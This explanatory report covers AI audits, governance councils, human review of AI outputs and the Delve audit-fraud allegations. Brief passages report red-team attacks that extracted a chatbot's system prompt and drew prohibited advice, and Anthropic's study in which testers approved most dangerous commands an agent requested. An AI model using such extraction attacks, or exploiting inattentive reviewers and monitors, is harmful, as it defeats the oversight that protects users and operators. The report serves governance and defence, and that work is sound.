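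The rise is probably too large to be chance, but the documents may not be the only cause, because staff also edited the prompt three times in eight weeks. It is unclear how often the rebuilds happened, because the paper calls them weekly but reports three in six weeks. The 7.1% figure is unclear too, because 7.1% of 500 is 35.5 answers. Averaging several runs could produce half an answer, but the paper does not mention this.

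The researchers also found missing records and tests. The chatbot's logs left out the temperature setting, and a third of its 42,000 fine-tuning examples had no documented source. None of the 14 entries in the risk register covered the multi-step regulatory reasoning that the model had gained through fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the bias test with 500 questions, three of the eight features depended on the user's implied demographics.

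They also tried 200 attacks, which extracted the system prompt 23% of the time and produced prohibited advice 8% of the time. The paper reports that both figures "exceeded" the threshold, but the formula gives a minimum pass rate, and these are failure rates. The pass rates are 77% and 92%. Both would miss a minimum of 93%, but the second would meet a minimum of 90%. The paper does not give the chatbot's threshold, so readers cannot check the result.

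The text generator did not mark its output in machine-readable form. Its filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of 150 technically true but misleading claims. Its product descriptions varied with demographics, and nobody had recorded what its fine-tuning data over-represented. Only the missing marks clearly breach the Act, because the articles cited for the other three findings apply to high-risk systems. The chatbot's two "penalty-triggering" violations cannot yet lead to fines under the high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027.

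### How far to trust the comparison

Reproducing all 12 findings is encouraging, but a method that finds only 78% of problems would reproduce all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹²), even if the findings were independent, and these came from just two systems. The framework also reflects Paul and Nandy's own reading of the law, as they acknowledge, and its "43 of 43" coverage score means only that it ran all its own criteria.

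The paper reports no false alarms, but it does not say whether anyone counted them. It also does not say whether the people who wrote and ran the checks already knew the manual findings. If they did, they could have adjusted the checks to match, even unintentionally. Comparing the checks with the manual audit also would not reveal any problems that both methods missed. A stronger study would set the criteria in advance, plant known faults in new systems, and have separate teams run the two methods.

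For the chatbot, the framework took 18 hours and the manual audit took 72, a saving of 75%. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the framework had flagged, so most of the saving came from spending less time collecting evidence. The figures apparently exclude the time needed to write the rules and tests. If that took a hypothetical 270 hours, the organisation would need five audits to recover it. More frequent checks could also use up the saving. A full 18-hour review every week would take 936 hours a year, compared with 288 for four manual audits, although a week with few failures should need much less.

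### Are 50 reviewed answers a day enough?

Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy say this falls "far short" of the sample needed to detect a "5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. Whether they are right depends on what "detect" means.

If 5% of answers are bad, a reviewer needs to check 59 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, by the same sample-size formula as in testing. Checking 50 gives a 92% chance.

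Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points takes about 385 answers:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.05²

Here *p* is the true share of bad answers, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The formula gives 385 in the worst case, where half of all answers are bad, but only 73 if about 5% are bad. Fifty answers are therefore far too few only if the team has no idea how good the chatbot is and wants a precise estimate every day.

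The 0.4% is also misleading, because the sample size needed hardly depends on how many answers the chatbot gives. A random sample of 50 is about as informative for 12,000 answers as for 120,000. Over a week, the staff would review 350 answers, enough for a 97% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 1% of answers. A better criticism is that the staff reviewed answers only after customers had received them, so they could find bad advice but not stop it.

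### ETSI's method for continuous audits

Paul and Nandy built a particular set of checks. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), from the European standards body ETSI, describes how an organisation can design and run its own checks. The AI Act does not require this method, and following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The organisation first lists the requirements that apply to its system. It then translates each into a risk, a measurable requirement, a metric, a limit and a method of measurement. Software collects the evidence, compares it with the limits and updates the system's status. The checks can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to events such as falling performance or a security anomaly. If the results fall outside the limits, the organisation has to withdraw or adjust the system's status.

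ETSI is more careful about measurement than Paul and Nandy. It requires organisations to justify each limit by the system's purpose and risk, and to identify sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system. If the testing tool contains AI, such as an LLM judge, they must also account for its uncertainty.

The specification's examples show how much a pass still depends on the limit. In one, an assistant summarises support tickets, and a scanner checks its outputs and logs for personal data every week and after each release. The limit is 0.5% and the scanner reports 0.3%, so the system passes. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But if the insurer's assistant leaked data in 0.3% of its replies, 30 customers a day would be affected. The insurer could keep its limit of zero by having a person check each alarm and counting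 only confirmed leaks.

The other example concerns a model that forecasts demand for products. It uses the Population Stability Index (PSI), which measures how much the mix of data has changed:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a storm raises the share of flood questions at the insurer from 10% to 30%, and all other questions fall from 90% to 70%. The PSI is 0.20 × ln(3) + (−0.20) × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.27. This exceeds the limit of 0.20 in ETSI's example, which would make the system "non-conformant" even though the assistant may be working perfectly. For a chatbot, a high PSI is better treated as a reason to test the assistant on more flood questions than as a failure.

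ETSI also allows self-assessment, in which the organisation responsible for the system audits itself, but asks the auditor to remain independent and objective. Automated measurements do not achieve this when the team responsible for the system also chooses the metrics and limits, so such checks are monitoring rather than an audit.

### From legal duties to checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the Act than Paul and Nandy do but leaves more work to the user. It divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 activities for verifying them. Of these activities, 13 are tests of how a system behaves or performs, and the other 53 are controls, such as keeping version histories, assigning responsibilities and holding internal audits.

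Many of these controls would be hard to automate fully, and the tests need further work. One test checks whether the organisation has a way to detect drift, but does not specify how much drift is acceptable or what should happen next. Paul and Nandy's formulas and triggers help fill that gap. The longer list covers organisational duties that their pipeline leaves out, including quality management.

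Buscemi and colleagues illustrate their list with a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. The system is not generative, so the example does not show how well the method suits a chatbot. The entries also mix completed work, such as tests with simulated attacks, with plans, such as a future notice that the AI is active. An auditor who uses such a list should record completed and planned work separately.

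### The insurer's release rules

The insurer could combine these ideas in a few rules. The details are invented.

| Change | Tests | If a test fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or system prompt | All five behaviour tests | The old version stays in use |
| New policy wording | Questions about the excess and cover under the affected policies | Staff answer questions about those policies |
| New tool or access right | Attacks, simulated claims and a review of the risk tier | The tool stays off |
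| No known change | 950 new questions about the excess every week | The claims director decides whether to suspend the assistant |

The weekly test needs a different pass mark from the release test, which allows at most one error in 950 replies. If the insurer used the release pass mark every week, even an assistant with an error rate of 0.1% would fail about one week in four.

For the weekly test, the insurer could instead raise an alarm at nine errors. An assistant with an error rate exactly at the 0.5% limit would then set off the alarm in about 5% of weeks, and one whose rate had risen to 2% would do so in more than 99%.

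## Human oversight by governance councils and reviewers

People oversee AI systems at two levels. A governance council, a standing committee with members from several departments, decides which systems an organisation may run and on what conditions. Reviewers check individual outputs or actions, such as a claim just opened by the insurer's assistant. A council that meets once a month cannot stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer. A claims handler may see the same mistake every day but usually has no power to switch the assistant off.

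### Who sits on a council and how it decides

Much of the advice on who should sit on a governance council comes from companies that sell governance services. IBM Promontory's *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a 2026 guide for banks that also advertises IBM's products, proposes an "AI Council" of senior managers from model risk, compliance, information security, the business units and a centre of AI expertise. The council would approve standards, settle disputes about how serious a system's risks are, and deal with problems that staff escalate. The board of directors would approve the overall framework and the amount of risk the bank takes.

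IBM's list includes no customer representative. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, recommends including patients or other members of the group a system is meant for, alongside technical, clinical, ethical and legal experts. The insurer could give a seat to the head of its complaints department, who hears about wrong answers that the digital team never sees.

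A council's voting rules affect how few members can approve a system and how often the council can make decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) was written for companies that develop AI, but its questions about majorities and quorums also apply to organisations that deploy it. A quorum is the minimum attendance for a valid vote. On a seven-member council with a quorum of four, three people can approve a system if a majority of those present is enough. A quorum of six would raise that minimum to four votes, but the council would reach its quorum less often. If each member attends 80% of meetings, independently of the others, the council would miss a quorum of four about 3% of the time and a quorum of six about 42% of the time.

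Schuett and colleagues warn that strict rules can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction only delays a proposed system, but it leaves a faulty one running if it is already in use. Suppose only the council can stop the insurer's assistant, and a fault adds 200 wrong answers a day. If the council meets monthly, the fault would continue for about 15 days on average before the next meeting, costing customers $30,000 at the earlier estimate of $10 per wrong answer. Organisations should therefore require fewer people to stop a system than to approve one.

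| Decision | Who can take it at the insurer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Approve a high-tier use | A majority of all seven members, without the vote of the system's owner |
| Approve a medium-tier use | A named risk specialist, within five working days |
| Stop a system | Any council member, the system's owner or the engineer on duty |
| Restart it | The council, after seeing a successful retest |
| Overrule the council | The chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board |

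Writing this down fills a common gap, since Joshi and colleagues found that many governance frameworks do not make clear who is accountable for which task. Whoever has the power to stop a system also needs the technical means to do so. IBM recommends setting criteria in advance for withdrawing a version, so that staff can isolate a faulty one within minutes. An auditor can check this by asking the engineer on duty to isolate a version in a test copy of the system.

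### What a council should see before it approves

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for medical AI, lists what an oversight body should approve before a hospital uses a system, including the intended use, prohibited uses, the data the system depends on, a named owner, monitoring metrics, a route for reporting incidents and a procedure for updates. Most of these items transfer easily to the insurer. A council also needs test results and an estimate of the remaining loss, because a well-described system can still work badly.

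| Item | The assistant's file (invented) |
|---|---|
| Intended and prohibited uses | Answers questions about home cover; never handles a reported injury alone |
| Limits and test results | Stated the excess correctly in 949 of 950 replies; the limit allows one error |
| Residual risk | $800 a day, which customers bear |
| Open findings | Some replies quote last year's wording; deadline January 31 |
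| Monitoring | 950 new questions about the excess every week |
| Means of stopping it | A switch that the engineer on duty last tested in November |
| End of approval | After 12 months, or sooner if the model, documents or tools change significantly |

The team that wants approval usually prepares this file. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may withhold or delay information, or bury the important part in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. They expect the most objective information to come from internal audit and outside assurance providers. At the insurer, the testers could send their results straight to the council, so that the council does not rely only on the digital team's slides.

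### One queue or several tiers

If a single committee reviews every proposal, harmless ones wait behind difficult ones. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) interviewed 17 leaders at a global financial services firm, which *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* calls "FinCo". Employees had begun using unapproved AI tools, so FinCo spent close to a year writing a comprehensive policy. It also set up regional committees that met monthly to review low- and medium-risk cases, and a corporate committee that met quarterly to review high-risk ones.

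At FinCo, a low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Employees needed sign-off from the legal team and a committee even to use the secure chatbot the firm had built for safe experiments. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before, and the board ordered a redesign.

In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) propose sorting requests with a short online form instead. They would route each request according to its risk, its novelty and whether the company already has suitable safeguards.

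| BCG's tier | What belongs there | Expected share | Time or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Common, low-risk uses, such as summaries of internal meetings | At least 75% | Hours, with no wait for approval |
| Trust but verify | Higher but familiar risks with proven safeguards | Up to 20% | Days |
| Strategic review | High or new risks, such as drafting credit memos | 5% to 15% | A thorough review by experts from several departments |
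| Prohibited | Uses with unacceptable risks | Not given | Refused |

The percentages are a consultancy's expectations rather than measurements, but an example shows why sorting helps. Suppose 40 proposals arrive each month and the council can examine ten. In a single queue, the backlog grows by 30 a month. After six months, 180 proposals are waiting, and a new one will take a year and a half to reach the council. If only 5% to 15% need the council, it receives two to six a month, which is below its capacity.

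Letting most low-risk uses go ahead without a committee meeting saves time. Risk ratings alone do not shorten the wait. FinCo already used them to decide which committee would hear a case, but its low-risk cases still had to wait for a meeting.

Tiers create a different danger: a risky use could be wrongly assigned to self-service and skip review. At 40 proposals a month, about 360 of the year's 480 would go through self-service. If 2% of those are wrongly placed there, about seven risky uses would start each year without a review. A random check of 30 self-service uses would have only a 46% chance of including any of them. Comparing every use's stated purpose with its actual permissions would be more effective, because software can automatically detect that a supposed meeting assistant reads customers' medical records.

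Reviewers can also misjudge a system because it is familiar. BCG's example for the second tier is a customer service chatbot that a company extends to a new product line. If the insurer extended its assistant from home insurance to health insurance, the model and software would stay the same, but the customers' data and the harm from a wrong answer would be different.

### What MIT's research adds

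van der Meulen and colleagues recommend the least governance that still controls the risk. They sort governance mechanisms into principles, policies, people, processes and platforms, and FinCo had all five. Its platform was sound, but the approval process around it made the platform hard to use. When a platform logs conversations and masks personal data automatically, as FinCo's did, a committee has less reason to approve each user.

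Another highly regulated organisation in the research sorted projects into three risk tiers. High-risk projects went to a committee, medium-risk projects could use platforms with built-in controls, and teams on low-risk projects worked on their own with approved tools. The organisation also periodically reviewed projects to see whether their risk had changed.

The researchers suggest tracking how long decisions take as well as how many incidents occur. This is useful because a committee that measures only incidents can always improve its record by approving less. Long waits and growing unapproved use are signs of too much governance, while more incidents or gaps in the audit trail are signs of too little.

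The evidence for this approach is limited. FinCo is one firm, and the briefing does not report results from its redesign. In the centre's earlier research, organisations with well-developed "minimum viable" policies made complex decisions in half the time, but well-run organisations may be better at both developing policies and making decisions. In another case, a financial firm placed a risk officer in a development team from the start, and the team later passed an audit with no findings. The insurer could do the same, but someone else would have to challenge the system because the officer would have helped to build it.

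### How councils fail

| Failure | Evidence an auditor could find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The council approves without evidence | Minutes that record approvals, but no test results dated before the meeting | No vote without a complete file |
| Delay drives staff to unapproved tools | Longer waits, and more unknown AI services in the network logs | Low-risk uses go ahead without a meeting |
| The council has no authority over revenue | No profitable launch that it ever refused, delayed or changed | Written power to block a launch, and a record of every time somebody overrules it |
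| Nobody looks again after approval | Approvals with no end date, for systems that have since gained tools or data | Approvals that expire |

Lack of authority over revenue is the hardest failure to fix, because the people who benefit from a launch are often senior to those who question it. For three years, Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that could embarrass the company but not stop it. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the 11 members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues.

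Incentives also matter further down the organisation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that principles, policies and committed leaders were associated with most responsible AI practices, but that incentives were critical for expensive ones, such as audits and adversarial tests. If an insurer rewards its digital team only for launching on time, the team will have a financial reason to resist a council's demand for thorough tests.

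### Whether councils change outcomes

Very few studies measure whether a council changes what an organisation does. The most direct evidence comes from research ethics rather than companies' AI products. *ESR* (2021) describes a university that withheld grants in a major AI programme until researchers had completed an ethics review. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. This shows that a review can get researchers' attention when funding depends on it, but the researchers judged the effect themselves, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review.

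*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examined what authors did after reviewers raised ethical concerns and a conference rejected their paper. In 11 of 25 cases the research itself apparently changed before resubmission, in six the authors had already followed the practice in question, and in eight nothing apparent changed. The researchers selected cases for variety, so these numbers do not show how common each outcome is. One author rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. A team at the insurer could likewise reword its application without changing the system, so a council that objects to a system should ask for a new test as well as a revised application.

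The evidence on companies mostly concerns how oversight is structured. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where it formally remains in place, for example when ethics teams can only give advice. The study relies on public documents, which rarely show why a company made a decision, and all four companies had already attracted controversy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committees at only three of 12 AI developers, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

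Boards are becoming more involved in overseeing AI, at least formally. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 US companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that leading developers agreed, under a voluntary accord in September 2026, to set up board committees to evaluate auditors' reports. Neither fact shows that a board has prevented a failure. A large company could produce better evidence by introducing council review in some departments a year before others and comparing their incidents and launch times.

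### Approval, later review and sampling

Reviewers of individual outputs can work in three ways, and most organisations need a mixture.

| Method | What it can achieve | Its limit | Use at the insurer (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Stops a mistake before it takes effect | Every case waits, and approving becomes a habit | A handler approves each claim that the assistant opens |
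| Review afterwards | Corrects the cases that a complaint or alert points to | The customer may already have paid for a repair | Staff read every conversation that leads to a complaint |
| Random sampling | Estimates how often the system fails | Most failures stay undiscovered | Two people grade 100 random replies each week |

Requiring a reviewer's approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, while reviewing a sample suits frequent outputs where each mistake does little harm. The insurer should keep its random sample separate from the complaints, because complaints leave out errors that nobody noticed.

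### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the insurer wanted a person to check all 10,000 daily conversations, at two minutes each.

10,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a day

333 hours ÷ 8 hours = about 42 full-time reviewers

The assistant also works at weekends, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the insurer needs about 58 people, before allowing for breaks and holidays. At an invented $30 an hour, they would cost $10,000 a day, five times the $2,000 that wrong answers cost customers before any controls. Even perfect reviewers would not be worth this much, unless the estimate leaves out rare and very large losses.

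Checking only selected cases takes far less time. The filter described earlier blocks 218 answers a day, and one person spending two minutes on each could check them in a little over seven hours. If the assistant opens 100 claims a day and a handler needs ten minutes for each, two people can approve them all. However, the filter lets 80 wrong answers through, and reviewers would not see most of those. IBM advises banks to assign reviewers to the most material systems and to keep extra staff ready for incidents.

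Managers under pressure may cut the review time from two minutes to 20 seconds per conversation, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 42 to seven. The logs would still show that a person had approved every conversation. An auditor should therefore look at how long each approval took, and try some of the checks to see how long they need.

### How often reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People who review AI outputs are prone to it because most of the outputs they see are correct, though how prone they are depends heavily on the person and the task.

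Some of the best data on routine approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval.

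A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Only requests that they should refuse show whether reviewers are paying attention. To test this, Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command, caught 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have caught 943.

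Anthropic used this study to promote the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The drop over a session is still a strong warning for anyone who plans to have people approve hundreds of similar items. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

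Experts who make real judgements seem to do considerably better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made new errors by following wrong AI suggestions about 7% of the time, and were often reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there were too few to be sure. It did appear to make them more severe.

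In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants received incorrect AI advice on easy identification tasks. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public. The testers' results measure something different, so they cannot be used with these percentages to rank the groups. Because over-reliance varies between groups, an organisation cannot assume a single rate for its own staff.

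*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on AI explanations, also supports this. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. A claims handler who examines one disputed claim is in a similar position to those experts, but one who clicks through 300 replies a day is more like Anthropic's testers.

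### Ben Green's objection to required oversight

Some researchers doubt that organisations should rely on reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others require that people can use their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. All assume that people can oversee an algorithm well enough to prevent harm.

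He argues first that people mostly cannot oversee these systems effectively. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He then argues that an ineffective safeguard makes matters worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise consider too flawed to use, and it moves the blame for mistakes from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

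Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the police disciplined two officers. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that those who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers.

Later experiments weaken the first step, at least for experts doing familiar work. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for example by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A reviewer who catches only some errors can still be useful if other controls deal with the rest.

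That reply holds only if reviewers do not introduce too many errors of their own. Suppose the insurer's assistant opens 100 claims a day, and two are mistaken. A handler who catches one of the two but wrongly rejects 3% of the other 98 prevents one error and creates about three. Green describes a similar problem among American judges, who often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, in ways that increased detention and racial disparities.

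The second step is more convincing because it does not depend on how good the reviewers are. Management could blame even excellent handlers for a faulty system by citing their approvals after every mistake. The objection is strongest where human review is the main reason for allowing a system. It is weaker at the insurer, where the assistant cannot pay claims and can access only the logged-in customer's records, whatever the handlers do.

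Green would keep human review. He proposes that a public agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain approval through a public process. A company's council can adopt the first part by not counting reviewers as a control until someone has measured how many errors they catch.

### What makes review work

Reviewers need enough time to do the check. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests limiting how many similar items one person handles in a row. The effort each answer requires also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the insurer's handlers can approve a claim with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, the software encourages approval.

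They also need the expertise and information to disagree with the assistant. A handler's screen should show the original conversation and the policy, ideally before it shows the assistant's conclusion. Highlighting suspicious cases saves time, but people may check less carefully when there is no warning. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a related problem among clinicians. Withholding some of the AI's predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed cases.

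A reviewer has authority if they can act on a doubt, which the AI Act also requires for high-risk systems. The insurer should make sure that handlers don't miss productivity targets because they rejected many claims for good reasons.

Finally, reviewers rarely learn about the errors they missed, so they have little chance to improve. The insurer can plant known mistakes among the claims and replies they check, remove any that get through before they affect a customer, and tell the reviewers how they did. The results also improve the estimate of the system's own error rate:

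true errors = errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers find 12 real errors in 1,000 replies and catch 60 of 100 planted ones, there were probably about 20 real errors. The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. The estimate also works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the insurer should copy them from past complaints and audit findings. The insurer should report the catch rate to the council, which may have approved the assistant assuming that handlers would catch most mistaken claims.

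## Outside audits and certificates

The hypothetical insurer can test its own assistant, but it cannot inspect the supplier that runs the rented model. It has to rely on a report or certificate from an outside assessor, which the supplier shows to buyers. The common kinds of reports and certificates support quite different conclusions.

| Assurance | Who pays | What the assessor examines | Does anyone test the AI's behaviour? | How long the result holds |
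|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The supplier | Controls over a service and its customers' data | Not normally | It covers a past date or period, and buyers usually expect a new report each year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certified organisation | How the organisation manages its AI | The auditor checks that the organisation evaluates its systems, but need not test them | Three years, with a check at least once a year |
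| STAR for AI | The supplier | Level 1: nothing, as the supplier assesses itself. Level 2: an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and an automated grade for the supplier's answers | No | One year for the answers, three for the certificate |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The company that sells the AI agent | The agent's controls and its responses to attacks and difficult requests | Yes | One year, with new tests at least every quarter |

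### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the standards for SOC reports, and a licensed accounting firm has to sign them. A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

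A Type I report gives an opinion on the design of the controls as of one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, often between three and twelve months. Suppliers advertise "SOC 2 compliance", but accountants never use that term in these examinations, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine.

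In the report, the supplier describes its system and asserts that the description is accurate. The auditor gives an opinion and describes the tests of each control and their results. If somebody else writes the results before the auditor has tested anything, the report is worthless as independent evidence, even if the controls are good.

The insurer could infer from a sound Type II report that its model supplier removed departing engineers' access and encrypted stored conversations during the period the report covered, but it could infer almost nothing about hallucinations. Even a report that includes processing integrity would help only if the supplier had defined a control for the accuracy of answers and the auditor had tested it.

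### Certificates for AI management and AI agents

ISO publishes the requirements for an AI management system but leaves certification to separate bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what those bodies need, including auditors who understand AI and enough time for each audit. A national accreditation body can check that a certification body meets these requirements. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate. An accredited certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found a working management process within the stated scope, but an assistant covered by it could still get the excess wrong in 2% of replies.

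The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At level 1, the supplier publishes its answers to a questionnaire based on the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, so a buyer learns only what the supplier claims. At launch, level 2 combined answers graded by the language model described earlier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the only part that involves an outside audit.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what the insurer cares about. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, released it in 2025. An auditor reviews the controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, hallucinate or misuse its tools. A buyer can infer that the tested version performed acceptably on those attempts. If the insurer connects the agent to its own 20,000 documents, the insurer has a different workload to test. A buyer should also ask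 how many attempts the testers made, because an agent that fails about 1.5% of the time could still get through 200 attempts without a failure.

### The Delve case

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. It reached a valuation of $300 million. Most of the dispute about it concerns SOC 2, but Delve also advertised help with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework in its AWS product listing.

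In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that the company had exposed a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had made the spreadsheet public, that the linked reports were drafts, and that clients' audit reports remained valid.

A detailed accusation followed in March 2026 from the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026), who claimed in *Delve* to work for one of the clients and to have investigated with people from several others. The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Commentators have overstated what this figure shows. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) presents it as 493 nearly identical reports that differed only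 in company name and logo. DeepDelver does allege that most of the text came from one template, but 493 is the number of files that contained the one stock sentence. On its own, that is weak evidence, since many companies use the same controls and describe them in the same words.

DeepDelver found 259 Type II reports with the same test procedures and conclusions. All 259 stated that nobody could test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If 95% of companies lose no customers in such a period, the chance that 259 independent companies all lose none is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. All 259 also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the result they gave was about the absence of security incidents, not whether the company had insurance. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of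 its business.

But these files were drafts. The pattern strongly suggests that the results in them did not come from separate tests, although an auditor could in principle have replaced the standard text after doing the work. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve fabricated evidence. The platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings, ten default risks and three invented security incidents, which clients could accept with a click. It also allegedly marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done nothing. The last allegation is the most serious because editable templates would not explain it, but it rests on DeepDelver's own account.

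Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejected the accusations. The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Delve supplied draft reports based on templates |
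| Evidence | Delve provided fake evidence | It provided starting points for customers to edit | The platform contained ready-made minutes, policies and forms |
| Auditors | Firms signed reports without proper checks | The firms are independent and accredited, and customers can choose others | Delve offered customers a network of audit firms |
| Leak | Delve left the spreadsheet open to the public | An attacker bought the product under false pretences and took internal data | A confidential spreadsheet about clients' audits got out |

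Delve's response attributes the overlap between reports to standard controls and to templates from auditors. It does not explain why unfinished drafts already contained test results.

Delve's tone changed in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had halted automation that interacts with audit workflows, and offered all active customers free new audits. These steps do not prove fraud, since a company might take them either to repair bad audits or to reassure worried customers. Kaushik also called the affair a cyberattack and a smear campaign, but even if he is right about the motive, it has no bearing on whether the auditors tested anything.

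The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three clients that announced a move to rival platforms. Another customer, Scape, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true. A discredited report leaves a buyer without evidence about the controls, but it doesn't show that they failed.

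In the profession's latest step on record, the AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, according to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, online in June 2026. The institute does not name the vendor. It promises action against members whose audits broke professional standards, and it helps regulators with referrals to the state boards that license accountants. As Chio noted in May, the allegations remain unproven.

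### What the AICPA has said about software vendors and auditors

Accountants had raised concerns before the Delve article appeared. According to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*, the AICPA had issued an alert warning that some vendors' websites listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed. In February 2026, an accountant told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers would differ only in the client's logo.

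The institute does not object to the software or to every business relationship with its makers. Its concern is control over the audit. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April, lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence or ability to follow the standards:

- The auditor depends on one vendor for most of its clients, so an unfavourable opinion could cost it much of its business.
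- The vendor sells software and audit as a package and sets the audit fee.
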